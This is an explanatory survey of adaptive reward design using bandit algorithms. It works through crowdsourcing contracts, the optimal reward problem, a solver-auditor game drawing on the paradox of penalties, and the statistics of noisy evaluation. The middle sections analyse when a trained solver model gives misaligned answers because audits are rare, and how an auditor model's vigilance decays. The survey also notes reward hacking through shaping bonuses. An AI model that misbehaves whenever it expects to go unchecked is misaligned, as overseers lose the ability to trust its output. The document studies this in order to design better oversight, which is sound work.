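# Adaptive reward design in principal-agent settings with bandit methods under noisy feedback

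## The problem: choosing rewards for an agent whose response is unknown

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it cannot dictate or fully observe. Employers face this problem with employees, and regulators face it with firms. The principal influences the agent mainly through a reward scheme, a rule that assigns rewards and penalties to outcomes the principal can observe. Economists call such a rule a contract, but "reward scheme" also covers the numerical rewards that developers use to train AI models.

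The principal must choose a reward scheme without knowing how the agent will react. One approach is to try several schemes in turn, measure what each produces, and shift towards the better ones. Algorithms for doing this come from the study of the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty.

On an online marketplace for small tasks, for example, a requester posts a page for proofreading and offers a bonus for good work. A worker decides whether to take the job and how much care to spend on it. The requester sees only the finished page, which is imperfect evidence of care because careful workers make mistakes and careless ones get lucky. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan model this situation formally in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014). Each worker picks the level of effort that maximises expected payment minus the cost of the effort, and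 effort determines only the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A new worker arrives in every round, with costs and skills that the requester never learns. The requester can change the contract between rounds, based only on past outcomes.

### Reward, value and measurement

Suppose a correct page is worth $1.00 to the requester, a faulty page is worth nothing, and the bonus for a correct page is 20 cents. (Base pay is the same throughout and can be left out.) The bonus is the reward, which the requester pays to change what the worker does. The principal value is what the outcome is worth to the requester after any bonus is paid, which is 80 cents for a correct page and zero for a faulty one. To compare schemes, the requester would need the average principal value over all the workers who might turn up, but it can only estimate that average from the pages returned.

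Reward and principal value are less directly linked when the agent is a model in training. The requester pays for a bonus, so it enters the principal value directly. A training reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, and raising it does not in itself reduce the principal value. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train a coding model alongside a second model that checks its code, and they keep the two models' rewards separate from the table of values that expresses what the principal wants. They define a model as having an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

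The estimate can be wrong because of noise, which is random error that averages out, or bias, which is systematic error that averaging does not remove. The typical error due to noise in an average over n independent pages shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many pages halves it. Ho and colleagues point out that checking some kinds of work is as hard as doing it, and that a requester can get around this by mixing in items whose answers it already knows and basing pay on those. If the known items are typical of the rest, the resulting score is noisy but unbiased. If they are easier, the score is biased upward, and using more of them does not correct it.

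### Two levels of optimisation

Write r for a reward scheme, θ for the agent's behaviour (for a model, its weights) and W(θ) for the average principal value of that behaviour. Let θ*(r) be the behaviour that the agent adopts under scheme r. The principal's problem is then

max over r of W(θ*(r)).

The problem has two nested optimisations. In the inner loop, the agent learns under a fixed reward scheme. In the slower outer loop, the principal changes the scheme. The principal can influence θ only through its choice of r.

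The notation assumes that each scheme produces a single response, but a worker may be indifferent between two levels of effort that differ greatly in value to the requester. Ho and colleagues assume that a worker always breaks such ties in the same way. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites several recent algorithms for bilevel problems whose inner problem has more than one best answer.

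According to *Learning to Lead* (2025), a principal can predict the agent's response to any mechanism if it knows the agent's reward function and the distribution of agent types, and can rely on the agent to be rational. It can then choose rewards by calculation. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) do this for contracts in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*. At the agent's best action, a small change of action brings the agent no gain. Differentiating that condition shows how the best action shifts when the contract changes slightly, and the chain rule then gives the effect on the principal. The method recovers the known answers in textbook models and also works for contracts with no closed-form solution. It requires the agent's utility to be a known, differentiable function with a proper peak at the best action.

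Even when the principal knows exactly how the agent will respond, the best reward is generally not a copy of the principal's own values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example with a language model that initially gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Standard alignment methods maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty has weight 1, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward. If the developer uses the user's true values as rewards, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 0.23 and the user's average value is 1.23. If the rewards are instead 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the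 probability rises to 0.69 and the average value to 1.69. The exaggerated rewards do better because they offset the model's initial slant.

Exaggeration needs a limit because a very large reward can push the model to produce incoherent text that still scores well. Wang and colleagues therefore cap rewards at a maximum B. They prove that the best capped scheme gives a reward of B to every answer whose true value is above a threshold and nothing to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value of the answers the model produces when steered by this scheme.

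### Trying a scheme and looking

All of this depends on having a formula for θ*(r), which principals rarely have. The requester does not know how burdensome its workers find effort. A developer cannot write down what a language model will do after hundreds more training steps under new rewards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat the whole map from r to W(θ*(r)) as a black box. The principal can try a scheme, let the agent adapt, and take a noisy reading of the resulting value. That reading gives no direct information about untried schemes or about which way to adjust the current one.

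These are the conditions of a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different, unknown rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a random payoff from that arm's fixed distribution. It gets no information about what the other arms would have returned. Here each arm is a reward scheme, the payoff is the measured principal value, and the controller is the algorithm that picks the next scheme.

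The controller has to divide its rounds between exploration, which means trying schemes to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the scheme that looks best so far. The standard measure of how well it does this is regret. If μ(a) is the true average value of arm a, μ* the value of the best arm, and aₜ the arm chosen in round t, then

R(T) = μ*T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Regret is the total value a principal loses compared with one who knew the best arm from the start and always used it. Ho and colleagues define this benchmark relative to a given set of candidate contracts, and note that the best possible contract may lie outside the well-behaved class they consider. A controller with almost no regret can therefore still be using a poor scheme if every scheme on its list is poor.

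AI training also differs from the basic model in that the same agent responds every round. In the marketplace, a new worker arrives each round, drawn at random from the same population, so a scheme's true value stays constant. A model in training retains what it learned under earlier schemes, so the value of a scheme can change over time.

### Three bonuses and one misleading trial

Suppose the requester is considering three bonuses for a correct page and tries each on ten pages. The numbers below are invented. The requester sees only the two columns on the right.

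| Bonus | Correct in the long run | True value per page | Correct out of ten | Measured value per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $0.40 | 6 | $0.60 |
| 20 cents | 75% | $0.60 | 6 | $0.48 |
| 50 cents | 85% | $0.425 | 9 | $0.45 |

The 20-cent bonus is the best scheme. The 50-cent bonus produces slightly better work, but the improvement isn't worth the extra cost. In the trial, though, the workers without a bonus were lucky and the 20-cent group was slightly unlucky, so paying no bonus looks best by a clear margin. With ten pages each, no bonus will beat the 20-cent bonus in about one trial in seven.

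If the requester has 10,000 pages to post and commits to no bonus after this trial, it loses 20 cents on each of the remaining 9,970 pages, for a regret of nearly $2,000. Testing each scheme on 100 pages instead would cost $37.50 in regret, from the 200 pages spent on inferior schemes. It would also reduce the typical error in the estimated difference between the top two schemes from about 19 cents to about 6, against a true difference of 20. The larger test is well worth its cost for 10,000 pages, but a requester with only 300 pages would use them all on the test. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how long the principal will use the chosen scheme. Bandit algorithms improve on a fixed test by moving trials away from schemes that already look clearly worse.

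A longer test does not remove bias. Suppose the requester scores workers on known-answer pages that are easier than the rest. Workers get 70% of these pages right without a bonus and 80% with the 20-cent bonus, so the measured values settle at 70 cents without the bonus and 64 cents with it. The requester then wrongly chooses the scheme without a bonus even after a long test, and grows more confident in that choice with every additional page.

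### The optimal reward problem

In machine learning, the idea of searching for a reward function goes back to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers had usually given the agent their own objective as its reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues separated the two in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They use a fitness function to score everything that happens over an agent's lifetime, and define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Fitness here is the principal's value, and the search has the same two levels as before.

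One of their experiments shows how large the difference can be. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid of dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird can see the worm only from the same square, and when it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. With a reward only for eating, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average over 200 runs, compared with 60.5 when it moved at random. The best reward in the search put a small weight on eating (0.147) and a large one on actions the bird had not taken recently (0.989), and with that reward it ate 408.7. The bird's planning treats its current view as a full description of the world, so it keeps expecting food where it once found some and gets stuck. A reward for novelty keeps it moving through the corridors. The experiment is tiny and its design favors this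 result, but it shows that a designer can get far more of what it wants by rewarding something else.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), call this the "optimal reward problem", in which the objective is given and the designer chooses the agent's reward. By definition, the optimal reward can never do worse than the objective itself, as long as the objective is among the candidates. But a search that relies on noisy scores can settle on a reward that does worse, as the requester did. Searching also takes a lot of computation. In another of their experiments, Singh and colleagues simulated 54,000 reward functions. Sorg and colleagues avoided testing so many by adjusting the reward along a gradient during a single lifetime of the agent, which they could do because they knew how their agent turned rewards into plans.

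The optimal reward problem is easy to confuse with reward shaping, an older practice in which designers add rewards to speed up learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when such additions are harmless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. Over a long run the additions cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting state remains. The agent cannot influence that term, so the best policy does not change. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the ranking of all other policies also stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. For example, an agent that earns a bonus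 for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can keep collecting bonuses by going in circles.

Shaping of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged and tries to help the agent learn it faster. Singh and colleagues object that this is of limited use to an agent that will never reach that policy, because its lifetime is too short or its observations are too limited. The foraging bird needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour. The optimal reward problem allows such a change, and the designer's objective determines whether it is an improvement.

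Researchers have since used bandits to select payments, shaping rewards, reward models and reward profiles, with different measures of success. Ho and colleagues' controller selects payments and measures success as the value of the finished task minus the pay. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) selects among shaping rewards for simulated robots and scores each by how well the trained robot does on the actual task. The candidates do not have to satisfy the condition of Ng and colleagues, so a bad one can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Training a robot to completion on every candidate would take too much computing.

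*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) chooses among reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer and may inherit noise and bias from their preference data. Its controller's score is the negative of the language model's training loss, so it is high when the language model readily learns to tell the answers the reward model prefers from those it rejects. This score is not a close measure of principal value, since a reward model with a consistent bias could score well. Agarwal and colleagues choose among eight reward profiles, each a list with one number per outcome, and score them by estimating principal value on problems held out from training. Each profile sets the rewards of two agents, the model that writes the code and the model that checks it.

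## How rewards shape both the agent's conduct and the auditor's vigilance

When two agents respond to each other, a reward set for one also changes what the other does. A penalty for wrong answers makes the solver, the model that attempts a task, more careful. The auditor, the model that checks the attempt, then finds fewer errors and gains less by looking for them. Agarwal and colleagues study this interaction in a small game and use it to argue that a principal should keep changing the rewards instead of fixing them once.

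### The game and its equilibrium

For a given prompt, the solver produces an aligned answer with probability p_align and a misaligned one otherwise. In coding, an aligned answer might be a correct program and a misaligned one a plausible program that fails. The auditor orders an audit with probability p_audit, without knowing which kind of answer it has received. An audit is a costly procedure, such as a human review or a debate between models, that determines whether the answer is aligned. In the simplest version of the game, its verdict is always right.

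The solver receives r_A if its answer passes an audit or is not audited, and a lower amount, r_M, if an audit finds the answer misaligned. It also gains Ω from every misaligned answer, whether or not the auditor catches it. Ω represents the incentive to misbehave that ordinary training can create, for example when human raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for auditing an aligned one (a false positive), and loses r_audit for every audit. It receives nothing if it does not audit.

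An aligned answer therefore earns the solver r_A for certain, while a misaligned one earns it p_audit·r_M + (1 − p_audit)·r_A + Ω on average. The difference is the solver's deterrence margin:

I1 = p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

Training pushes the solver towards alignment when I1 is positive and away from it when I1 is negative. An audit earns the auditor (1 − p_align)·r_catch − p_align·r_fp − r_audit on average, which rearranges to the audit margin:

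I2 = r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp).

With r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = r_fp = 1 and r_audit = 0.2, I1 is 1.5 when the auditor checks everything, so the solver moves towards alignment. Once the solver is always aligned, I2 is −1.2 and the auditor stops checking. Without audits, I1 is −0.5 and the solver moves towards misaligned answers. When all its answers are misaligned, I2 is 0.8 and auditing is worthwhile again. There is therefore no equilibrium in which the solver is always or never aligned and the auditor always or never checks, because one side can always gain by changing its behaviour alone.

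The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides randomise and each is indifferent between its two options. Setting both margins to zero gives

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) and p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

With the numbers above, the solver is aligned 40% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. The table shows what happens when the principal changes one reward at a time. Its last column gives the share of all answers that are both misaligned and unaudited.

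| Reward profile | p_align | p_audit | Misaligned and unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.40 | 0.25 | 45% |
| r_M lowered from −1 to −3 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 52.5% |
| r_catch raised from 1 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 22.5% |
| r_catch raised from 1 to 11 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| r_fp lowered from 1 to 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 15% |

The harsher penalty halves auditing but does not change alignment, so more misbehaviour goes undetected. Rewarding the auditor more for catching misbehaviour does raise alignment, but with diminishing returns. Alignment cannot reach 100% in this equilibrium as long as auditing good answers lowers the auditor's payoff, because an auditor facing a perfect solver would stop auditing.

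Since audits are expensive, the principal would prefer an aligned solver and no audits. Agarwal and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium only if Ω is zero. A solver that is always aligned and always audited is an equilibrium only if auditing good answers carries no penalty for the auditor or earns it a reward. If Ω is at least as large as the gap r_A − r_M, even constant auditing does not deter the solver.

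### The paradox of penalties

Economists had studied the same problem in law enforcement. In 1968 Gary Becker modelled the offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the probability of detection times the punishment. If the probability of detection is fixed, a harsher punishment must reduce crime. The solver's margin has the same form. At an audit rate of 0.25, lowering r_M from −1 to −3 raises I1 from zero to 0.5, and the solver becomes more careful.

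Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected to treating the probability of detection as fixed. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the probability of rain that way, because the decision does not affect the weather. A driver deciding whether to speed, however, faces police who prefer to enforce the law when people break it and to save the effort when they don't. Tsebelis called confusing these two situations the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island. He proved that in the equilibrium of his police-public game, a higher penalty leaves the frequency of crime unchanged and reduces the frequency of enforcement.

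The result follows from the indifference condition. The auditor is willing to randomise only if the solver misbehaves just often enough for an audit to break even. That rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs, not on the solver's penalty. Rewards for good conduct don't lower it either. Tsebelis showed that welfare measures, which make obeying the law more attractive, reduce enforcement but not crime. For the solver, raising r_A from 1 to 3 widens the gap r_A − r_M by the same amount as lowering r_M to −3, and has the same effect.

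Tsebelis's own theorems make the limits of his argument clear. It compares equilibria, and he thought a harsher penalty could plausibly reduce crime until the police adjusted. It also requires the game to keep its mixed equilibrium. Cutting the solver's gap below Ω, for instance, would change behaviour completely. As evidence, he cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that studies had not rigorously confirmed that penalties deter crime. This is only weak support, since the same studies are compatible with a modest deterrent effect. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, nevertheless judged that his central criticism of decision-theoretic policy analysis had survived extensive commentary.

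Tsebelis concluded that a principal who wants less misbehaviour should change the monitor's payoffs. As Agarwal and colleagues recount, Becker and George Stigler had already proposed in 1974 that enforcers be paid enough to make collusion with offenders irrational. Penalties are still useful on this view, because they achieve the same level of compliance with less monitoring. A manager who sets the rules for subordinates might raise penalties for that reason alone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the principal weighs the cost of audits against the misbehaviour that goes undetected.

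Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, model enforcement when nobody can observe how hard the monitor works. They find that harsher punishment can undermine deterrence because it lowers the maximum monitoring the principal can induce. If the monitor is strongly motivated to curb misconduct for its own sake, the results reverse, and higher payments for detections lead to less monitoring and more misbehaviour. The auditor in the solver-auditor game has no such motive and responds only to the rewards in the profile.

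### Experiments with people

Heiko Rauhut tested the paradox with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig, in an experiment described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them "inspectees", who could steal from one another, and the other half inspectors. In each of 30 periods, it formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with each inspector responsible for one inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low punishment and others with the high one, to separate the effect of punishment from the effect of time.

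In the notation of the solver-auditor game, r_catch is 10, r_audit is 5 and r_fp is zero. The equilibrium rate of theft is therefore 5/10, or 50%, under either punishment. The equilibrium rate of inspection is the thief's gain divided by the punishment, or 5/6 (83%) under the low punishment and 5/25 (20%) under the high one.

Rauhut (2006) estimated in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* that the high punishment reduced theft by 21 percentage points, although the predicted change was zero. Inspection also fell, as Tsebelis predicted, but by 15 points instead of the predicted 63 or so. Inspectors still inspected too often under the high punishment for theft to be profitable, and potential thieves responded by stealing less.

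Rauhut and Junker compared these results with simulated players who perceive others imperfectly or make partly random decisions. They concluded that punishment deters crime because people are less strategic than game theory assumes. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, analysed the same choices with a model in which players respond to what their opponents have done so far, and found that people learn slowly in this game. Slow learning could also explain the results, because fifteen periods under each punishment may have captured only the short run, in which Tsebelis also expected penalties to work.

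In *Encouraging compliance* (2014), Nosenzo and colleagues studied fines and bonuses in another laboratory inspection game. Standard theory predicts that, in their game, fines for non-compliance improve behaviour and bonuses for compliance make it worse. The same logic can produce both this prediction and Tsebelis's result, although the two look opposite. If the authority collects the fine, a larger fine makes inspection more profitable and so raises the equilibrium rate of compliance, whereas if it pays the bonus, a larger bonus makes inspecting a compliant person more costly and so lowers that rate. Such a bonus works like a higher r_fp in the solver-auditor game, where raising r_fp from 1 to 2 would cut alignment from 0.40 to 0.27. In the experiment, fines did improve compliance.

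In a more recent experiment, monitors did the reverse of what the paradox requires. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One person could take a donation meant for the German Red Cross, and a monitor chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Either a participant chose the sanction for a detected taker from four levels, or the computer drew it at random. Monitors chose higher detection probabilities for higher sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it. Taking declined as the sanction rose.

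The potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection probability, so Friehe and colleagues asked them to guess it. On average, their guesses hardly varied with the sanction, but of 225 people, 77 expected more monitoring at higher sanctions and 74 expected less.

These monitors spent money on detection even though they had no financial reward for a catch, and they apparently took a deliberately severe sanction as a sign that enforcement mattered. This is a reason to be cautious about applying human results to AI training, where the auditor's vigilance depends on its training signal. An auditor model without a similar disposition could follow its payoffs more closely than Rauhut's inspectors did, which would make the paradox stronger.

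### When the judge makes mistakes

The game so far assumes that every audit reaches a correct verdict. Agarwal and colleagues add two sources of error. First, with probability ε, an answer the solver intends to be aligned turns out misaligned, or vice versa. Second, the judge who resolves an audit may reject good answers and accept bad ones.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the judge condemns 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A solver that aims for alignment is right 90% of the time, so an audit condemns it with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. A solver that aims for misalignment faces condemnation with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Good intentions therefore reduce the risk of condemnation by 0.48, where a perfect judge and an error-free solver would reduce it by 1. The deterrence margin shrinks to match:

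I1 = 0.48·p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The audit rate that makes the solver indifferent rises from 0.25 to 0.5/(0.48 × 2), or about 0.52. A worse judge can make deterrence impossible at the same penalties. If the judge flagged 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, the factor of 0.48 would fall to 0.16 and the required audit rate would be 1.56, which is impossible because the rate cannot exceed 1. The principal would have to widen the gap r_A − r_M from 2 to more than 3.1 for constant auditing to deter misbehaviour.

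Noise also makes the auditor's payoffs depend on the judge's verdict instead of the truth. The auditor receives the catch reward whenever the judge rules an answer misaligned and incurs the false-positive cost whenever the judge rules one aligned. The table compares the equilibria under this noise with those under accurate verdicts and an error-free solver. For the noisy game, alignment is how often the solver tries to give an aligned answer.

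| Catch reward | p_align, no noise | p_audit, no noise | p_align, noise | p_audit, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

With a catch reward of 4, the solver always aims for alignment and the auditor still checks every answer. An audit of this solver ends in condemnation 26% of the time, so it earns the auditor 0.26 × 4 − 0.74 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.10 on average. The auditor switches to permanent auditing once the catch reward exceeds about 3.6. Of the 26 condemnations in every 100 audits, 18 fall on correct answers, so most of the auditor's catch rewards come from the judge's mistakes. Even if the solver never erred, these mistakes would make it worthwhile to audit every answer at any catch reward above 5.

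Agarwal and colleagues consider this pure equilibrium undesirable because the principal pays for an audit of every answer, even though it appears to keep both agents behaving well. A high catch rate can also be a poor sign of vigilance, since more than two thirds of the "catches" in this example are wrong.

The model treats the judge's error rates as fixed, but human judges may react to the penalty itself. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) gave laboratory participants noisy evidence of a defendant's guilt. Participants were less likely to punish when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain, and they were far more averse to punishing the innocent than to acquitting the guilty. As an invented example, suppose that lowering r_M to −3 makes the judge condemn only 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With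 a catch reward of 1, the auditor would then lose 0.28 per audit on average, even if the solver always aimed for misalignment. The auditor would stop auditing, and the harsher penalty would have made alignment worse.

### Whether learning reaches the equilibrium

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the agents reach it. Tsebelis argued that they would, even without rational calculation, because people and police who switched to whichever action had recently brought higher rewards would end up at the same mixed equilibrium.

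Later work on learning in games contradicts this for a large class of learners. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies "follow the regularised leader" algorithms, which favour the options with the best cumulative payoff while avoiding abrupt jumps. It proves that an equilibrium can be stable and attracting under these algorithms only if it is strict, meaning that each player has a single best response. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, since players who randomise are indifferent between at least two options. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends the result to learners with only partial information about their payoffs. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) surveys the same pattern across several versions of the theory.

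The solver-auditor game shows why. Under exponential weights, a standard member of the family, the log-odds of alignment, ln(p_align/(1 − p_align)), rise at rate I1, and the log-odds of auditing rise at rate I2. If alignment starts above its equilibrium level and auditing starts at equilibrium, auditing declines because errors are rare. Alignment then declines because audits are rare, auditing recovers, and alignment follows. With very small steps, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium indefinitely. With larger simultaneous steps, each step lands slightly outside this loop, so the swings grow.

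The equilibrium still gives the average probabilities. Over one full cycle, the log-odds of alignment return to their starting value, so I1 must average zero. p_audit must therefore average Ω/(r_A − r_M), which is 0.25 in the example. By the same argument, p_align averages 0.40. The paradox of penalties therefore holds for long-run averages in this model, even though the probabilities never converge.

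### Should the rewards keep changing?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that because the game has neither a pure equilibrium nor a stable mixed one, rewards that change over time can hold the agents near a point that is not an equilibrium, such as one with an aligned solver and no audits. Models adjust gradually, which gives a controller time to react before good behaviour decays. Agarwal and colleagues do not guarantee that the procedure converges.

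*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) contains the nearest proven result. It shows how a mediator who adds payments to a game can guide learning agents to a chosen pure equilibrium, with an average payment per round that shrinks towards zero. The payments can shrink because agents have no reason to deviate once they reach the equilibrium. An aligned solver without audits does have a reason to deviate, Ω, so the theorem doesn't apply.

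Fixed rewards can also put the mixed equilibrium very close to the principal's goal. With a gap r_A − r_M of 50 and a catch reward of 119, the example has an equilibrium at 99% alignment and 1% auditing. This equilibrium is hard to learn because, at those rates, the auditor would catch a misaligned answer about once in every 10,000 answers, so it would almost never receive the reward meant to keep it auditing.

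Changing the rewards does not remove this trade-off. If the gap r_A − r_M is at most G, I1 must average at least zero for alignment not to decay in the long run, so p_audit must average at least Ω/G, however the controller times its changes. A fixed scheme that holds the gap at G has exactly that average. For exponential-weights learners, a changing scheme therefore cannot sustain alignment with fewer audits than the best fixed one. It may still reduce the swings around the average, which matters if a principal cares about the worst periods.

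A better justification for changing rewards is that training runs are finite, and developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Suppose heavy auditing has brought the solver to 99% alignment and the auditor then stops. With Ω at 0.5, the log-odds of alignment fall from 4.6 by half a unit per unit of training time, so alignment takes nearly five units to drop to 90%. A controller that ends training within that window leaves the principal with an aligned solver and little auditing, even though that state would not have lasted if training had continued. Continuing to train such a pair of models under a fixed reward profile would test the theory directly by showing whether their performance decays.

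The gain from misbehaviour may also change during training, and Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by giving Ω a time index. A penalty that deters the solver early could become too small later. This would justify adjusting the rewards even if learning under fixed rewards were stable.

Simpler methods can remedy the instability itself. In the solver-auditor game, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model pulls the log-odds of each behaviour back towards their initial values. This damps the cycle, so both agents spiral into a resting point under fixed rewards. However, the penalty also shifts that resting point towards the models' initial behaviour.

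A principal who can check answers during training has a stronger remedy. The game has no good pure equilibrium because an unaudited misaligned answer earns the solver the same r_A as an aligned one. In their coding experiment, however, Agarwal and colleagues run every program against tests and set a separate reward for a silent failure, a wrong answer that the auditor misses. If that reward is below r_A by more than Ω, the solver does better by being aligned even when nobody audits. An aligned solver with no audits is then a strict equilibrium under fixed rewards, and strict equilibria do attract learning agents. The theoretical case for changing rewards is therefore strongest where audits are the only source of information about the solver's conduct, and weaker for code that comes with tests.

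The theory and the bandit method also conflict on timing. To hold the agents away from equilibrium, the controller must act before they have fully adapted to the current rewards. A bandit algorithm must wait for them to adapt, because otherwise the value it measures does not reflect the reward profile it is testing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change profiles slowly. Regret is also measured against the best single profile, so it does not account for what a well-timed sequence of profiles could gain.

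## Measuring the principal's value from noisy samples

After each trial of a reward profile, the controller receives one number, an estimate of the principal's value. In the coding experiment, Agarwal and colleagues sort the models' results on the held-out problems into a few outcomes and average the values of those outcomes. The true value is an average over every task the principal cares about and every answer the models might give. The estimate differs from it because the tasks are only a sample and the models answer the same task differently each time. Judges also make mistakes, and where judging is expensive, some answers are never judged.

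### From outcomes to a number

The table gives the value that Agarwal and colleagues assign to each outcome, with invented shares to show how the average works.

| Outcome | Value | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, not flagged | 1.0 | 40% | 0.400 |
| Wrong answer, flagged (caught error) | 0.5 | 15% | 0.075 |
| Abstention | 0.1 | 20% | 0.020 |
| Correct answer, flagged (false positive) | −0.3 | 5% | −0.015 |
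| Wrong answer, not flagged (silent failure) | −1.0 | 20% | −0.200 |

The contributions add up to a principal value of 0.28. In the coding experiment, an answer cut off before its end scores zero.

Agarwal and colleagues chose these numbers to rank the outcomes by preference and attach less meaning to their exact size, but the size affects the average. Suppose a more cautious scheme produces shares of 30%, 10%, 45%, 3% and 12%, in the order of the table. Its value is 0.266, slightly below 0.28. If abstention were worth 0.2 instead of 0.1, the outcomes would rank the same, but the cautious scheme would have the higher value, 0.311 compared with 0.300.

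The table's values also conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' stated aim of making abstention preferable to a wrong attempt, and better sampling cannot fix this. The table assigns 0.5 to a caught error but only 0.1 to an abstention. If the auditor catches a share c of wrong answers, a wrong answer adds 0.5c − (1 − c) to the principal value on average, which exceeds the 0.1 for abstaining once c passes about 73%. In the extreme case of an auditor that flags everything, a solver that is always wrong scores 0.5 and one that is always right scores −0.3.

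### How many samples a comparison takes

Individual scores vary widely because most of them lie near the ends of the scale. In the example, the average of the squared scores is 0.644, so the variance is 0.644 − 0.28² = 0.566 and the standard deviation is about 0.75. The average of n independent samples therefore has a standard error, or typical random error, of about 0.75/√n.

Suppose two schemes differ by 0.02 and the principal wants that difference to equal two standard errors. The difference between two averages has a variance of 2 × 0.566/n, so

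n = 2 × 0.566/0.01² ≈ 11,300 samples for each scheme.

Even then, the measured difference will reach two standard errors only about half the time. For it to reach two standard errors four times out of five, the principal needs about 22,000 samples per scheme. Differences this small occur in practice. At the end of the main coding run, the controller's estimates for all eight reward profiles lay within 0.02 of one another. A controller doesn't need to settle every such comparison, because picking a profile that is 0.02 worse lowers the principal's value by only 0.02 per sample. But its final ranking of close profiles is weak evidence of which is better.

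### Why repeated samples of one task count for less

The calculation assumes independent samples. Eight answers to the same programming problem are not independent, because a hard problem tends to defeat the solver all eight times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into data variance, which comes from differences between tasks, and prediction variance, which comes from the model's varying answers to one task. With N tasks and K answers to each,

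(standard error)² = data variance/N + prediction variance/(N × K).

Raising K, the number of answers per task, reduces only the second term. For their main comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues use 200 tasks with eight answers each. If half of the variance of 0.566 came from differences between tasks, the standard error would be 0.040. Sampling 800 answers per task instead of eight would lower it only to 0.038, while spreading the original 1,600 answers over 1,600 different tasks would lower it to 0.019.

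Survey statisticians summarise the loss in a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of samples per group and c is the correlation between samples within a group. Here m is 8 and c is 0.5, so the design effect is 4.5 and the 1,600 answers carry as much information as about 356 independent ones. Agarwal and colleagues account for this by using the task as the unit when calculating confidence intervals. Evan Miller recommended such clustered standard errors for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations.

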